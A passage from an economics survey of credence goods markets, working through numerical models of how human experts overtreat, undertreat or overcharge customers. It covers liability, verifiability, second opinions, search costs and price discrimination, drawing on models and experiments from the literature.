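The seller earns more, 82.5 per customer, by giving everyone the minor treatment at 102.5. Customers know this and still come, because a three-in-four chance of a cure is just worth what they pay. But one in four has a major problem, which she recognizes and leaves uncured. Curing that customer would cost her another 80 and be worth 150 to him, so the average loss is ¼ × 70 = 17.5 per customer.

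More selective dishonesty wouldn't earn her more. Since customers can see which treatment they get, her profit depends only on what she sells, not on what the customer needs. If one recommendation earned more than the other, she would make it to everybody. If she makes both, they must earn the same, and the major one can't earn more than 50. So 82.5 is the most she can get.

This result depends on how common major problems are and how much a cure is worth. The expert earns more by undertreating everyone than by being honest if hv < C − c − d, which in the example means 37.5 < 70. If the chance of a major problem were above about 47 percent, customers would pay so little for a treatment that often fails that the expert would prefer to be honest, at prices of 70 and 150. The outcome would then be efficient, as Lemma 8 predicts, but customers would keep part of the gain that the lemma assigns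 to the expert. Above 87.5 percent, the lemma holds as written, because the monopoly price of the major treatment no longer exceeds 150. Even with one major problem in four, the expert would be honest if a cure were worth more than 280.

The model may overstate the harm, since the game ends after one treatment. A real customer whose minor treatment fails learns that his problem is major and can come back. If he needed no new diagnosis and the delay did no damage, the loss would shrink to the cost of a useless minor treatment for one customer in four, an average of 5 per customer.

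### Paying before the diagnosis

The expert could solve the problem by collecting some of her money earlier. Suppose she charges a non-refundable fee of 50 before the diagnosis, then 70 for the minor treatment or 150 for the major one. The total bills are 120 and 200, the same as under commitment. But by the time the customer hears that his problem is major, he has already paid the fee, so he accepts a further charge of 150 for a cure worth 150. The expert earns 50 on either treatment, so she has no reason to cheat.

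| | Prices | Expert's profit | Customer's gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Committed customers** | 120 and 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Free customers, honest treatment** | 70 and 150 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Free customers, minor treatment for all** | 102.5 | 82.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| **Free customers, advance fee of 50** | 70 and 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a fee of 50, a customer with a major problem is indifferent between accepting and leaving. A larger fee with smaller markups would give him a reason to stay. With a fee of 80 and prices of 40 and 120, for example, he is 30 better off if he accepts. Any fee from 50 to 100 gives the expert the full gain of 100.

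Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model rules out such a fee by assuming that an expert charges only what a diagnosis costs her. They made this assumption to reproduce the results of earlier papers, most of which took diagnosis fees as given. If the fee were allowed, Lemma 8's efficiency claim would hold for a single expert, but its prices would not. In practice, the fee would also create a temptation to diagnose carelessly, since the expert would already have been paid. The model avoids this problem by assuming that every diagnosis is perfect.

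### Where the two papers disagree

The dispute concerns only experts with market power, because competition keeps the price of the major treatment well below the value of a cure.

Hu and Lei (2023), in *Information transmission in monopolistic credence goods markets*, restate Fong, Liu and Wright's game in a more general form, and their solution helps explain the fraud. The expert posts prices, learns the customer's problem, and either recommends a treatment or declines to offer one. The customer can accept the recommendation or go untreated. Diagnosis is free, and curing a major problem may be worth more to the customer than curing a minor one. With a single expert and free customers, these two values determine which kind of fraud appears. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, by contrast, use a single value v for both and remark that separate values would add notation "without changing any of the results".

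Suppose that diagnosis is free and that a cure is worth 60 to a customer with a minor problem and 220 to one with a major problem. The treatments still cost 20 and 100, and one problem in four is major. Fixing a minor problem creates a gain of 40 and fixing a major one a gain of 120, for an average of 60. An expert with committed customers would add a markup of 60 to each treatment, charging 80 and 160, and collect the entire average gain. This time a free customer would refuse the *minor* treatment, because 80 is more than the 60 it is worth to him. The largest honest markup is therefore 40, with prices of 60 and 140. In both examples, the right to refuse limits an honest expert's markup to the smaller of the two gains.

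At prices of 60 and 140, the expert can be honest, and customers keep 20 on average. But other equilibria give her the same profit of 40:

- She can recommend the major treatment to as many as a third of the customers with minor problems. At that rate, a customer who hears "major" has an even chance of really having a major problem. The treatment is worth 140 to him on average, so he still pays. The expert gains nothing from the lie, and the waste uses up the 20 that customers would have kept.
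- She can be honest but charge 220 for the major treatment. Customers then refuse it two times in three, which leaves her with an average of 40 on a major recommendation and no reason to make a false one. Nobody gets a wrong treatment, but most major problems remain untreated.

Now suppose that three in five customers have a major problem. An expert still can't earn more than 40 by being honest, but she can earn 56 by telling customers nothing and selling everyone the major treatment at its average value of 156, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. In this example, the change comes when half of all problems are major.

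The two papers therefore differ for two reasons. In some markets, the right to refuse makes honesty less profitable than fraud, and Lemma 8 is wrong about a single expert who can't charge an advance fee. In others, honesty and fraud are equally profitable. There Dulleck and Kerschbamer get honest treatment by assuming that an indifferent expert acts honestly, while Fong, Liu and Wright also count the dishonest equilibria. They state their result "for any parameter configuration", but an honest equilibrium also exists in some of those configurations.

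Fong and colleagues also compare verifiability with liability and find that liability sometimes makes the market more efficient. This happens in the original example, where a liable expert whose treatments are hidden charges everyone 140 and free customers accept because a cure is worth 150. Nothing is lost, whereas 17.5 per customer is lost when treatments are visible and she isn't liable. Under competition, verifiability was more efficient, because free customers undermined the uniform price but not the prices of visible treatments. If a single expert is liable and her treatments are also visible, she can charge 140 for either treatment, so the market is efficient in that case too.

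Some later work on monopoly still treats commitment as a side issue. Jost, Reik and Ressi (2021), in *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market*, don't examine the assumption because they hold that it matters mainly under competition. With visible treatments and no liability, it matters more under monopoly than under competition.

Fong, Liu and Wright also find that opportunistic experts may cheat more if some experts are honest by nature. A likely reason is that customers are more willing to believe a bad diagnosis when it may have come from an honest expert.

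### Honest because customers sometimes refuse

The uniform price of 140 works only because a cure is valuable enough. Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, studies a liable expert with hidden treatments in a market where a cure is worth too little for this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer translate his basic case into their model with two changes. The value of a cure exceeds the cost of the major treatment, but by less than the cost of a diagnosis (v − d < C < v), and the expert may send a customer away after diagnosing him.

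Let a cure be worth v = 105, with everything else as in the original example. A visit is still worthwhile on average, because the expected gain is 105 − 10 − 40 = 55. But no uniform price works:

- Customers will pay at most 95, since the diagnosis costs them 10. At that price, the expert would lose 5 on every major problem, so she turns those customers away.
- At a price of 100 or more, she would treat everyone, but nobody would come.

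Two different prices don't help if customers respond predictably, because the seller then effectively has only one price. If customers always accept the major treatment, she recommends it to everyone and charges the higher price. If they never accept it, she sells only the minor treatment.

The solution is for customers to accept the major treatment some of the time. The expert charges P = v = 105 for it and p = v − d/(1 − h) = 91.67 for the minor one. A customer told that his problem is major gains nothing by accepting and loses nothing by refusing, so he is willing to randomize. When the expert sees a minor problem, an honest recommendation earns her 71.67 for certain. A false one earns 85 if the customer accepts. The two are equally good if he accepts with probability

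(p − c)/(P − c) = 71.67/85 = 0.84.

Customers therefore refuse about 16 percent of major recommendations. The expert never lies, so economists call this a no-cheating result, but her honesty depends on the refusals. Everyone who refuses has a major problem, because only those customers receive a major recommendation. They have no other expert to visit, so about 4 percent of all customers stay untreated.

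Refusals lose only 0.2 per customer in this version. Each one wastes v − C = 5, which the assumption about v keeps below the cost of a diagnosis. The losses can be much larger when major problems are more harmful than minor ones. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2022) analyzes such a market, with free diagnosis and a minor treatment that costs the expert nothing. Suppose that a cure is worth 20 for a minor problem and 200 for a major one, the major treatment costs 100, and a quarter of problems are major. A liable expert with hidden treatments charges 20 for the minor treatment and 200 for the major one. She could bill a customer with a minor problem for 200 at no cost to herself, so even a one-in-ten chance that the customer accepts would earn her as much on average as honestly charging 20. To keep her honest, customers have to refuse nine in ten major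 recommendations. The market then produces a gain of 17.5 per customer out of a possible 40.

Li, Ouyang and Zhang ask what happens if such an expert's treatments also become visible. She can no longer bill for a major treatment without spending 100 on it, so a false recommendation is less tempting and customers can accept more often. In one equilibrium, she charges 20 and 120, everyone gets the right treatment, and the market produces the full 40. In others, she overtreats some customers. For example, she might recommend the major treatment in one minor case out of nine and charge 155 for it, with customers accepting 36 percent of the time. The market then produces only 20, which is still more than 17.5. The expert earns 20 in all these equilibria, so she has no financial reason to choose the efficient one. Li and colleagues conclude that adding verifiability to liability raises welfare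 even when it leads to overtreatment, because more major problems get fixed.

Fong's paper goes on to markets where the expert can tell her customers apart, and there she does cheat some of them.

### Customers who choose their own treatment

In all these models, the customer can buy only what the expert recommends. This assumption fits prescription drugs, but a taxi passenger can insist on his own route and an investor can pick a safer fund than the one his adviser prefers. In Hu and Lei's main model, the expert posts prices and gives advice, and the customer can then buy any treatment on the menu or none.

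Customers' extra freedom doesn't reduce the expert's maximum earnings. In the example with cures worth 60 and 220, she still makes 40 per customer when a quarter of problems are major and 56 when three fifths are. Setting a separate price for each customer after advising him wouldn't raise this maximum. Under any parameters, there is also an equilibrium in which customers gain nothing from consulting her. A free choice among treatments gives customers little protection if the expert sets the prices and is their only source of information.

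Customers might do better if they could trust the advice. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023), the expert publicly chooses a diagnostic test, and with some known probability she has to report its result truthfully. Otherwise she can report whatever she likes, and the customer can't tell whether she had to be truthful. Hu and Lei call the probability that she has to be truthful her credibility, and it could represent the chance that an inspector is watching.

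In the example with one major problem in four, an expert with no credibility earns 40. With full credibility, she charges 60 for a minor problem and 220 for a major one, tells everyone the truth and collects the entire gain of 60. As credibility rises from zero, her profit stays at 40 until credibility reaches a threshold, which is two thirds here. Above it, she chooses a test that reveals the problem perfectly and reports a "minor" result as "major" whenever she can. At a credibility of 80 percent, three in eight of the customers who hear "major" have only a minor problem. Customers know this proportion, so she can charge those who hear "major" 160 instead of 220, and she earns 48 on the average customer.

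Customers gain nothing at any level of monitoring above the threshold. Better monitoring reduces overtreatment, but the expert raises her price to match the greater value of her advice. Hu and Lei therefore argue against trying to protect customers by monitoring experts' advice while the experts control prices. Regulating prices is also risky, because a lower price can leave customers worse off if it discourages the expert from revealing what she knows.

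## Whether cheaper search makes experts honest

Customers of a single expert can refuse her advice but can't check it. Where there are several experts, a customer can pay for a second diagnosis. In theory, making second diagnoses cheaper can reduce fraud, but it can also increase it or leave it unchanged. Some countries already try this. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that since 2016 German law has let patients get a free second opinion before certain operations, such as those on the spine. Some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10 to 15 percent to customers who promise to get one.

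### Why honesty undermines itself

Take the earlier market with hidden treatments and prices of 70 and 100. Customers who trusted every expert wouldn't pay for a second opinion, so an expert who called a minor problem major would earn 80 instead of 50 without losing anyone. Wolinsky drew the puzzling conclusion that complete honesty is impossible at any positive search cost, however small. (The specialization equilibrium escapes the puzzle because there the posted prices make a diagnosis believable.)

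In the overcharging equilibrium, experts lied about a third of minor problems when a diagnosis cost 10. If the cost falls to 5, the equations have two solutions, in which experts lie about roughly 7 percent or 76 percent of minor problems. At a cost of 1, the figures are about 1 percent and 96 percent. A second opinion is worth little when almost all experts are honest or almost all lie, so as second opinions get cheaper, the market can settle closer to either extreme.

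Experts also need to have some profit at risk to stay honest. In the example, an expert earns 50 on each minor treatment if she is honest, and she risks losing that profit if she lies. Wolinsky (1994) finds in *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods* that such a markup on the cheaper service persists even under intense competition.

### When some customers search for free

If customers can see which treatment they get, competing experts in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model are honest whatever a second opinion costs. But customers in that model see every price before they choose an expert. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the visible treatments but drops the posted prices. A customer has to visit an expert to learn a price, and the expert quotes one only for the treatment she recommends. Because treatments are visible and the expert is liable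 for a cure, the only possible fraud is overtreatment.

Some customers, called shoppers, visit every expert at no cost and take the lowest price. The others, called searchers, pay for every visit after the first. Experts want a low price to win the shoppers but a high price to exploit the searchers, so in equilibrium they pick their prices at random from a range. The highest price in the range is the searchers' reservation price, the most they will pay before they prefer to try another expert. No expert charges more than that, so searchers always buy from the first expert they visit.

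This example rescales one of Cao and colleagues' numerical cases. It has two experts, 30 percent of customers are shoppers, and half of all problems are major. The minor treatment costs nothing to provide, and curing a minor problem is worth 10. The major treatment costs 30, and curing a major problem is worth 200.

| Cost of another visit | Minor problems that experts call major | Average price a searcher with a minor problem pays |
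|---|---|---|
| **16** | 14% | 12.3 |
| **12** | 46% | 23.8 |
| **8** | 77% | 35.3 |
| **2** | 0% | 5.2 |

Cheating increases as visits get cheaper, and then it vanishes.

The increase comes from what a searcher could gain by leaving. A searcher who is offered the major treatment at the top price might find a lower price elsewhere, or an honest expert who tells him that the minor treatment is enough. When a visit costs 12, the chance of a lower price is worth 3.9 to him and the chance of an honest diagnosis is worth 8.1. Together they equal the cost of the visit, so he is just willing to stay. If the cost dropped to 8 and nothing else changed, he would leave. In the new equilibrium, another visit is worth only 8 because more experts lie. The chance of an honest diagnosis is worth only 3.4, while the chance of a lower price is worth 4.6.

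This argument compares two equilibria but leaves out how a market would get from one to the other, and there is reason to doubt that it would. If visits cost 12 and experts lied about 50 percent of minor problems instead of 46 percent, searchers would expect less from another visit and accept prices up to about 46 instead of 44. Lying would then be more profitable than honesty, so it would spread further. At visit costs of 16, 12 and 8, the example also has an equilibrium in which experts call every problem major. The rising percentages in the table may therefore describe equilibria that real markets would rarely stay in.

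Cheaper search reduces cheating, as expected, when the major treatment costs little more than the minor one. If the major treatment costs 1 instead of 30, lowering the cost of a visit from 4.5 to 3.5 reduces cheating from 65 percent to 12 percent. An honest diagnosis then saves the customer little, so he searches mainly for a lower price. Prices are higher and more varied where cheating is common, so another visit is worth more there. With three or more experts, cheaper search can have both effects in the same market, reducing cheating where it is common and increasing it where it is rare.

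Adding experts doesn't reliably reduce cheating either. When the major treatment costs 1 and a visit 3.5, going from two experts to five raises cheating from 12 percent to 72 percent, because an honest expert is less likely to have the lowest price when there are more rivals. When the major treatment costs 30 and a visit 12, the same change lowers cheating from 46 percent to 35 percent.

Full honesty at low search costs relies on equal markups, as in Lemma 1. In the example with two experts, competition for shoppers keeps the top markup at 3.6 times the cost of a visit, provided that customers are willing to pay it. If a visit costs 2, the top markup is 7.2 on either treatment, and the top prices are 7.2 and 37.2. An expert who lied about a minor problem could earn no more than 7.2 from a searcher, and she would probably lose the shoppers to her rival. If a visit costs 4, the top markup would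 be 14.4, but nobody pays more than 10 to cure a problem he knows is minor. Only the major treatment can carry the full markup, so lying pays. Honesty therefore requires a visit to cost less than about 2.8. (Between 2.8 and 5.2, there may be no equilibrium in which all experts behave alike.)

Honesty also requires some customers to search for free. As the share of these shoppers approaches zero, the visit cost at which experts become honest also approaches zero. With no shoppers, experts charge the monopoly price however low the visit cost, a result that the economist Peter Diamond derived in 1971 for ordinary goods. Treatments must also be visible. If they were hidden, an expert who lied about a minor problem would save the 30 that a real major treatment costs her, and Cao and colleagues find that some cheating would then survive at any search cost.

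### Looking for an expert who suits you

Wolinsky's puzzle arises because customers who trust their experts have no reason to make a second visit. In *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, Liu and Moriya (2025) add a reason by letting some experts suit a customer better than others, as when a patient prefers one doctor's manner or an investor prefers an adviser who shares his approach. The customer learns how well an expert suits him when they meet, but the expert can't observe this. Treatments are again hidden, experts are liable for a cure, and prices are fixed. A customer can return to an earlier expert at no cost.

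Take the prices of 70 and 100 again, and suppose that a match is worth between 0 and 20 to a customer, with every value equally likely. If he has found a match worth m, the chance of a better one at the next visit is (20 − m)/20, and the average improvement is then (20 − m)/2. Another visit therefore gains him

(20 − m)²/40

on average. He should keep looking until this falls to the cost of a visit. If a visit costs 2.5, he stops at any match worth at least 10, which is his reservation value. Half of all customers stay with their first expert and half move on.

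Customers who move on to another expert can discover a lie by accident, even though they aren't checking the diagnosis. Liu and Moriya assume that the price difference, here 30, outweighs any difference in match, so a customer who has heard both "major" and "minor" always buys the minor treatment. An expert who lies about a minor problem can therefore sell only to a customer who hasn't seen anyone else and likes her enough to stop. With many experts in the market, an honest expert sells to half of her visitors with minor problems and earns an average of 25 per visitor. Lying would reduce her sales to a quarter of them and her average earnings to 20.

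In general, experts can all be honest in equilibrium if

(P − c)/(p − c) ≤ 1/q,

where q is the chance that a customer likes an expert enough to stop looking. In the example, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 2. The condition holds as long as a visit costs less than about 3.9. Cheaper visits make customers choosier, which lowers q and makes lying riskier.

Honesty is possible under this condition but not certain. If there are only two experts and both lie to everyone, each sells to two thirds of her visitors and earns an average of 53 per visitor with a minor problem. If she told the truth instead, she would sell to all visitors with minor problems but earn only 50 on each, so universal lying is also an equilibrium. With three experts, a liar earns an average of only 46 per visitor with a minor problem, so universal lying is no longer an equilibrium.

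Through this mechanism, a platform that screens out bad matches can make experts less honest. HomeAdvisor, for example, can leave out contractors who aren't free in the next two days. Suppose that a platform removes the worse half of the matches, so that the remaining ones are worth between 10 and 20. Customers raise their reservation value, but only from 10 to 12.9, and 71 percent of them now stay with the first expert they meet. Lying is then more profitable, because 71 percent of 80 is more than 50. In the only symmetric equilibrium without randomized advice, every expert now lies about every minor problem. Customers gain about 2.9 each from better matches and fewer visits, but three in four of them pay 30 more for a minor treatment. Liu and Moriya prove that screening makes honesty harder to sustain whenever good matches are at least as common as bad ones. If bad matches are more common,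 removing them could raise customers' standards enough to offset the effect.

The example also depends on the fixed prices. If many experts could choose prices, competition would cut the markup on each treatment to 10, giving prices of 30 and 110. An expert whose customer has a minor problem could then earn 10 by being honest or 90 by lying, and the risk of losing him would no longer deter her. Cheaper search strengthens the temptation to lie by reducing the honest markup further. If all match values are equally likely, honesty cannot be sustained even as the cost of a visit approaches zero. It can be sustained if near-perfect matches are rare, because experts then keep more of their markup. Liu and Moriya conclude that policies to encourage search will do more for honesty if regulators also control prices. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, find that experts are honest without price controls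 when search is cheap. In their model, an expert who lies about a minor problem must pay for a major treatment, whereas in Liu and Moriya's she only risks losing customers.

### Going back to the expert who failed

Liability rules out undertreatment in both of these models. Without liability, a customer may need a second visit because the first treatment didn't work. If a single expert undertreats everyone, letting customers return would limit the harm. In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) show that the prospect of a return visit can also be the reason an expert undertreats.

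In their model, some experts are always honest and the rest are opportunistic. Prices are fixed, and the major treatment is more profitable. A customer has time for two visits, and experts know which visit he is on. Returning to the same expert costs him less than finding a new one.

Suppose the minor treatment costs the expert 10 and sells for 20, while the major one costs her 30 and sells for 50. Finding an expert costs the customer 10, and returning to the same expert costs nothing. An opportunistic expert who meets a customer with a major problem can cure him at once and earn 20. If she sells him the minor treatment instead, she earns 10 and the treatment fails. He now knows that his problem is major and that she cheated him, but he goes back to her because any other expert would also charge him 50, and finding one would cost him another 10. She then earns another 20.

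The same expert may also tell customers with minor problems that they need the major treatment. If half of the experts are honest and half of all problems are major, the opportunistic experts give every new customer the wrong advice, and customers accept it because they would expect to spend more, 52.5, if they left. A customer who hears "major" pays 50 if he accepts, and one who hears "minor" expects to spend 45, including the possible cost of a second treatment.

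In this model, cheaper search reduces both kinds of fraud. When half of the experts are honest and finding an expert costs 10, opportunistic experts lie to every new customer if between 29 and 67 percent of problems are minor. When finding an expert costs 15, they do so if more than about 14 percent of problems are minor. Undertreatment also depends on the cost of returning to the first expert. If a rival were easier to reach, the customer would buy his major treatment from the rival, and the first expert would no longer profit from undertreating him.

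Xu and colleagues also find that customers can be worse off when more experts are honest, because customers then accept advice more readily and the remaining opportunistic experts exploit this. Giving experts access to customers' diagnosis histories can reduce undertreatment.

Customers may also gamble on a minor treatment without seeing an expert. Obradovits and Plaickner (2023) let them choose between an informed, liable expert and outside firms that sell only minor treatments. In their model, some customers buy treatments that don't work, others search wastefully, and total welfare can be highest when search is expensive.

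### Second opinions and the work of diagnosis

In the models so far, every expert knows what is wrong with the customer. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), experts have to work to find out, and customers can't see whether they did. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, all possible services in the model cost the same and sell at the same price, so an expert who knows the right one has no reason to lie. She is tempted instead to skip the work and guess. There are so many possible services that a guess is never right, and two experts agree only if both did the work. Customers therefore look for two matching recommendations.

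This is a new form of Wolinsky's puzzle. In any equilibrium with some effort, experts skip the work some of the time. If every expert worked hard, nobody would seek a second recommendation, and an expert whose advice nobody checks has no reason to work hard.

Letting customers compare prices as well as opinions makes the problem worse. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that price competition discourages experts' effort, and that limiting it through price controls raises welfare. This is probably because an expert recovers the cost of a careful diagnosis only through her profit on the service, and price cuts reduce that profit. In Liu and Moriya's model, low prices weaken honesty in a similar way.

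Experts may also respond to the threat of a second opinion by telling customers less. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Ingela Alger and François Salanié in which experts always recommend the major treatment, because a customer who knew his problem was minor could look for a lower price elsewhere. In a 2009 model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, experts sometimes undertreat customers to stop them from taking free advice to a competitor.

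### Second opinions in experiments

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment on whether second opinions reduce overtreatment. Participants playing experts were liable for a cure, and their treatments were visible. The experimenters fixed prices so that experts earned more from the major treatment than from the minor one. In some markets customers could consult only one expert, and in others they could pay for a second opinion, at either a high or a low cost.

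Overtreatment fell significantly when second opinions were available. When second opinions became cheaper, customers bought significantly more of them, but overtreatment didn't fall any further. The market became more efficient only when second opinions were cheap, because at the high cost, customers' spending on search offset the savings from fewer unnecessary treatments.

The experiment supports making second opinions available, but it gives little reason to expect that making them cheaper will improve experts' behavior. It can't settle the disagreement between the newer models, because its experts couldn't change their prices and its customers had no personal preference among experts. In a 2019 laboratory test of Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's ideas by Agarwal and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, second opinions led to more trade and more correct treatments, and cheaper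 search improved efficiency.

Field experiments have found weaker effects:

- **Dentists.** Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, ran the experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. He told some of them that he had put his X-ray on a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. Of these dentists, 27 percent recommended treatment, compared with 29 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.
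- **Computer repairs.** Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*, found that revealing another expert's opinion neither raised the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price.
- **Life insurance.** In an Indian study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, undercover customers told insurance agents what another agent had recommended. This made no difference overall, but the advice improved when the earlier recommendation had been a poor one. The agents may have wanted to outdo a competitor, or they may just have avoided suggesting something that the customer had already turned down.

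These experiments varied what experts heard about other opinions, not the cost of a second opinion, which is what the models vary. A dentist who hears about a website may doubt that the patient will act on its reply. The results are therefore weak evidence against the models, but they suggest that just mentioning a second opinion does little to protect a customer.

### What disagreement between doctors shows

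Insurers' mandatory second-opinion programs provide a different kind of evidence. Sarvary's *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions* reproduces 1985 *Business Week* figures on one American company, Owens-Illinois. A second doctor opposed 76 of 435 proposed operations, or 17 percent. The rate varied widely between types of operation, as this selection shows.

| Operation | Proposed | Opposed by the second doctor | Share opposed |
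|---|---|---|---|
| **Back** | 29 | 11 | 38% |
| **Knee** | 58 | 16 | 28% |
| **Hysterectomy** | 53 | 9 | 17% |
| **Gall bladder** | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| **Cataract** | 52 | 3 | 6% |
| **Hernia** | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| **All 13 types** | 435 | 76 | 17% |

Honest doctors could disagree about 17 percent of operations, so that figure isn't necessarily the share that surgeons proposed for money. Suppose that half of 100 patients need an operation and that every doctor is honest but misjudges one patient in ten, independently of other doctors. The first doctor proposes surgery for 50 patients, 45 who need it and 5 who don't. On average, the second doctor wrongly opposes 4.5 of the necessary operations and rightly opposes 4.5 of the unnecessary ones. The two doctors therefore disagree about 9 of the 50 operations, or 18 percent, and half of the second doctor's objections are mistakes.

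The rate at which experts disagree can also understate fraud. In the overcharging equilibrium with prices of 70 and 100, half of the customers who hear "major" from their first expert have only a minor problem. A second expert would contradict the first in a third of these cases overall, because she sometimes lies too. If every expert lied about every minor problem, a second opinion would never differ from the first.

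The variation between operations doesn't show whether the disagreements were honest, because a painful back leaves more room than a hernia both for honest disagreement and for selling an unnecessary operation. The doctors who gave second opinions may have had less to gain from surgery, since Sarvary notes that some specialized in opinions alone. That would remove one motive for recommending an operation but wouldn't make their judgment correct. If the surgeons knew that someone would check their proposals, they may also have dropped some doubtful ones beforehand, and these wouldn't appear in any count of disagreements.

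These figures show that a second opinion often changes the advice a patient gets. To identify fraud, researchers also need to know what the patient needed or what the doctor believed. Gottschalk and colleagues knew that their patient needed no treatment, so they could identify wrong recommendations without relying on another dentist's opinion. Dentists who could offer an earlier next appointment recommended significantly more treatment, which suggests that spare capacity influenced their advice. Some of the wrong recommendations may still have been honest mistakes. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) analyzes a market with both errors and fraud and finds that the two can offset each other. Better diagnosis does not always improve advice, because experts who get better at recognizing minor problems may also recommend unnecessary major treatments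 more often.

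## Customers who differ in need, value, knowledge or appearance

So far, every customer in the running example has had the same chance h of a major problem and, with a single expert, the same value v for a cure. Real customers differ in both, since an old car is more likely than a new one to need a replacement engine, and a courier loses more than a pensioner when his vehicle is off the road. An expert who can't see such differences may design offers that lead customers to sort themselves, while one who can see them may cheat only some customers.

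### One price list for everyone

In this example, a single expert provides visible treatments and isn't liable for the result. Customers must stay with her once diagnosed. The numbers are the usual ones (c = 20, C = 100, d = 10, v = 150), except that h is uniformly distributed across customers from 0 to 1. Each customer knows his own h, but the expert knows only the distribution.

Treating a customer correctly creates a gain of

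v − d − c − h(C − c) = 120 − 80h,

which runs from 120 for a customer who certainly has a minor problem down to 40 for one who certainly has a major problem. Everyone is worth treating, and the average gain is 80.

Suppose the expert posts one tariff, meaning one pair of prices, with the same markup m on both treatments. A customer comes if his gain is at least m, so a share (120 − m)/80 of all customers come. Her profit, averaged over everyone in the market, is

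m(120 − m)/80.

The expert's profit is highest, at 45, when m = 60 and the prices are 80 and 160. Three quarters of customers come and get honest treatment, and together they keep a surplus of 22.5. Customers with h above 3/4 stay home, which loses 12.5 of the possible surplus of 80.

This is Lemma 4 of Dulleck and Kerschbamer. The expert is honest for the same reason as in Lemma 1. She would earn at most 40 by giving everyone the major treatment and at most 24 by selling only the minor one. The remaining inefficiency is the usual one under monopoly, a price too high for some buyers.

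She excludes some customers whenever

C − c > (v − d − C) f(1),

where f(1) is the density of customers at h = 1. In the example, 80 is more than 40. At a markup of 40, everyone would come. Raising it by 1 would earn her about 1 more per customer but drive away one customer in 80, and each of those was worth 40 to her. She gains 1 and loses 0.5, so she raises it.

### Honest advice for some, the major treatment for the rest

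Now suppose she can post several tariffs, and each customer chooses one before the diagnosis. She can keep the honest tariff and add a second that charges 140 for the major treatment and, say, 50 for the minor one. Under the second tariff, her markup is 40 on the major treatment and 30 on the minor one, so she will give the major treatment to everyone who chooses that tariff. Customers know this, so they are sure of a cure at a total cost of 150 and break even.

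The quarter of customers who stayed at home now come, and her profit rises from 45 to 55. She also loses less when a customer leaves the honest tariff, because he buys the other one and she still earns 40 on him. She therefore raises the honest markup to 80, with prices of 100 and 180. Customers with h below 1/2 choose honest advice, and the others choose the major treatment without it. She earns 80 on each customer in the first half and 40 on each in the second, or 60 on average.

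In Lemma 5, the expert discriminates through the quality of her advice. She would like to sell honest advice to the high-risk customers too, at a lower markup, but the low-risk customers would then switch to the cheaper offer. She overtreats the high-risk customers to prevent this. A customer with h = 1/10 expects to pay 108 under the honest tariff, so he doesn't choose the overtreatment offer at a flat price of 140. A customer with h = 9/10 does, because he would expect to pay 172 under the honest tariff.

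Undertreatment could not serve this purpose. The customers most willing to gamble on the minor treatment are those who probably have a minor problem, and the expert already serves them most profitably. To draw them away from the honest tariff, she would have to accept a lower markup. *Price Discrimination in Markets for Experts' Services* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2003) shows that when there are more than two kinds of problem, she may offer several degrees of overtreatment, such as a tariff under which she never sells the cheapest repair but is honest about the others.

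Overtreatment wastes 80 whenever a customer in the second group has a minor problem, an average loss of 10 per customer across the whole market. This is less than the 12.5 lost when some customers stayed at home, so total surplus rises from 67.5 to 70. Customers with h above 3/4 add 10 to the surplus because they now get a cure, while overtreating those with h between 1/2 and 3/4, who used to get honest advice, reduces it by 7.5.

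No customer is better off, however. Those who still get honest advice pay 20 more for it, and all the others are left with no surplus. Total customer surplus falls from 22.5 to 10, so a regulator who cared only about customers would ban the second tariff.

The gain in total surplus also depends on how much a cure is worth. If it were worth 170 instead of 150, a single tariff would leave only one customer in eight untreated, and the second tariff would lower total surplus by about 1.9. The break-even value is about 163. Above 190, every customer would get honest treatment under a single tariff, so the second could only lower surplus. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2014) finds more generally that discrimination is more likely to raise surplus when a cure is worth little and the two treatments differ greatly in cost.

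Liability would remove the problem. A liable expert can charge 140 for either treatment, as in Lemma 2. Every customer is then sure of a cure at a known price, so they all value her offer equally, whatever their h. They all come and get the right treatment, and the expert collects the full 80. Differences in risk matter to a single expert only if her promise of a cure isn't binding. Dulleck and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sellers who can offer a warranty.

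### Customers who value a cure differently

If customers differ in v instead, an expert who discriminates undertreats some of them. If everyone again has a one-in-four chance of a major problem and v is spread evenly from 120 to 200, an expert with one tariff posts prices of 95 and 175, a markup of 75, and serves everyone with a v of at least 125.

An overtreatment tariff can't separate customers who value a cure differently. A cure is certain under either tariff, so a customer who values it at 200 compares the two prices exactly as one who values it at 120 does, and any overtreatment price low enough to attract the second would also attract the first. Offering the minor treatment with a risk of failure does separate them, because the first customer loses 200 if it fails and the second loses only 120.

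The expert's best second tariff sells everyone the minor treatment for 80. This is 35 less than the honest tariff costs on average (115), but it leaves the customer uncured one time in four. It is therefore the better deal if v/4 is less than 35, that is, for v below 140. A quarter of customers take it. The expert's profit rises from 70.3 to 71.25, and total surplus rises from 105.5 to 106.9 because the customers with a v below 125 now get some treatment. This time customers also gain slightly, because the price of honest advice stays the same.

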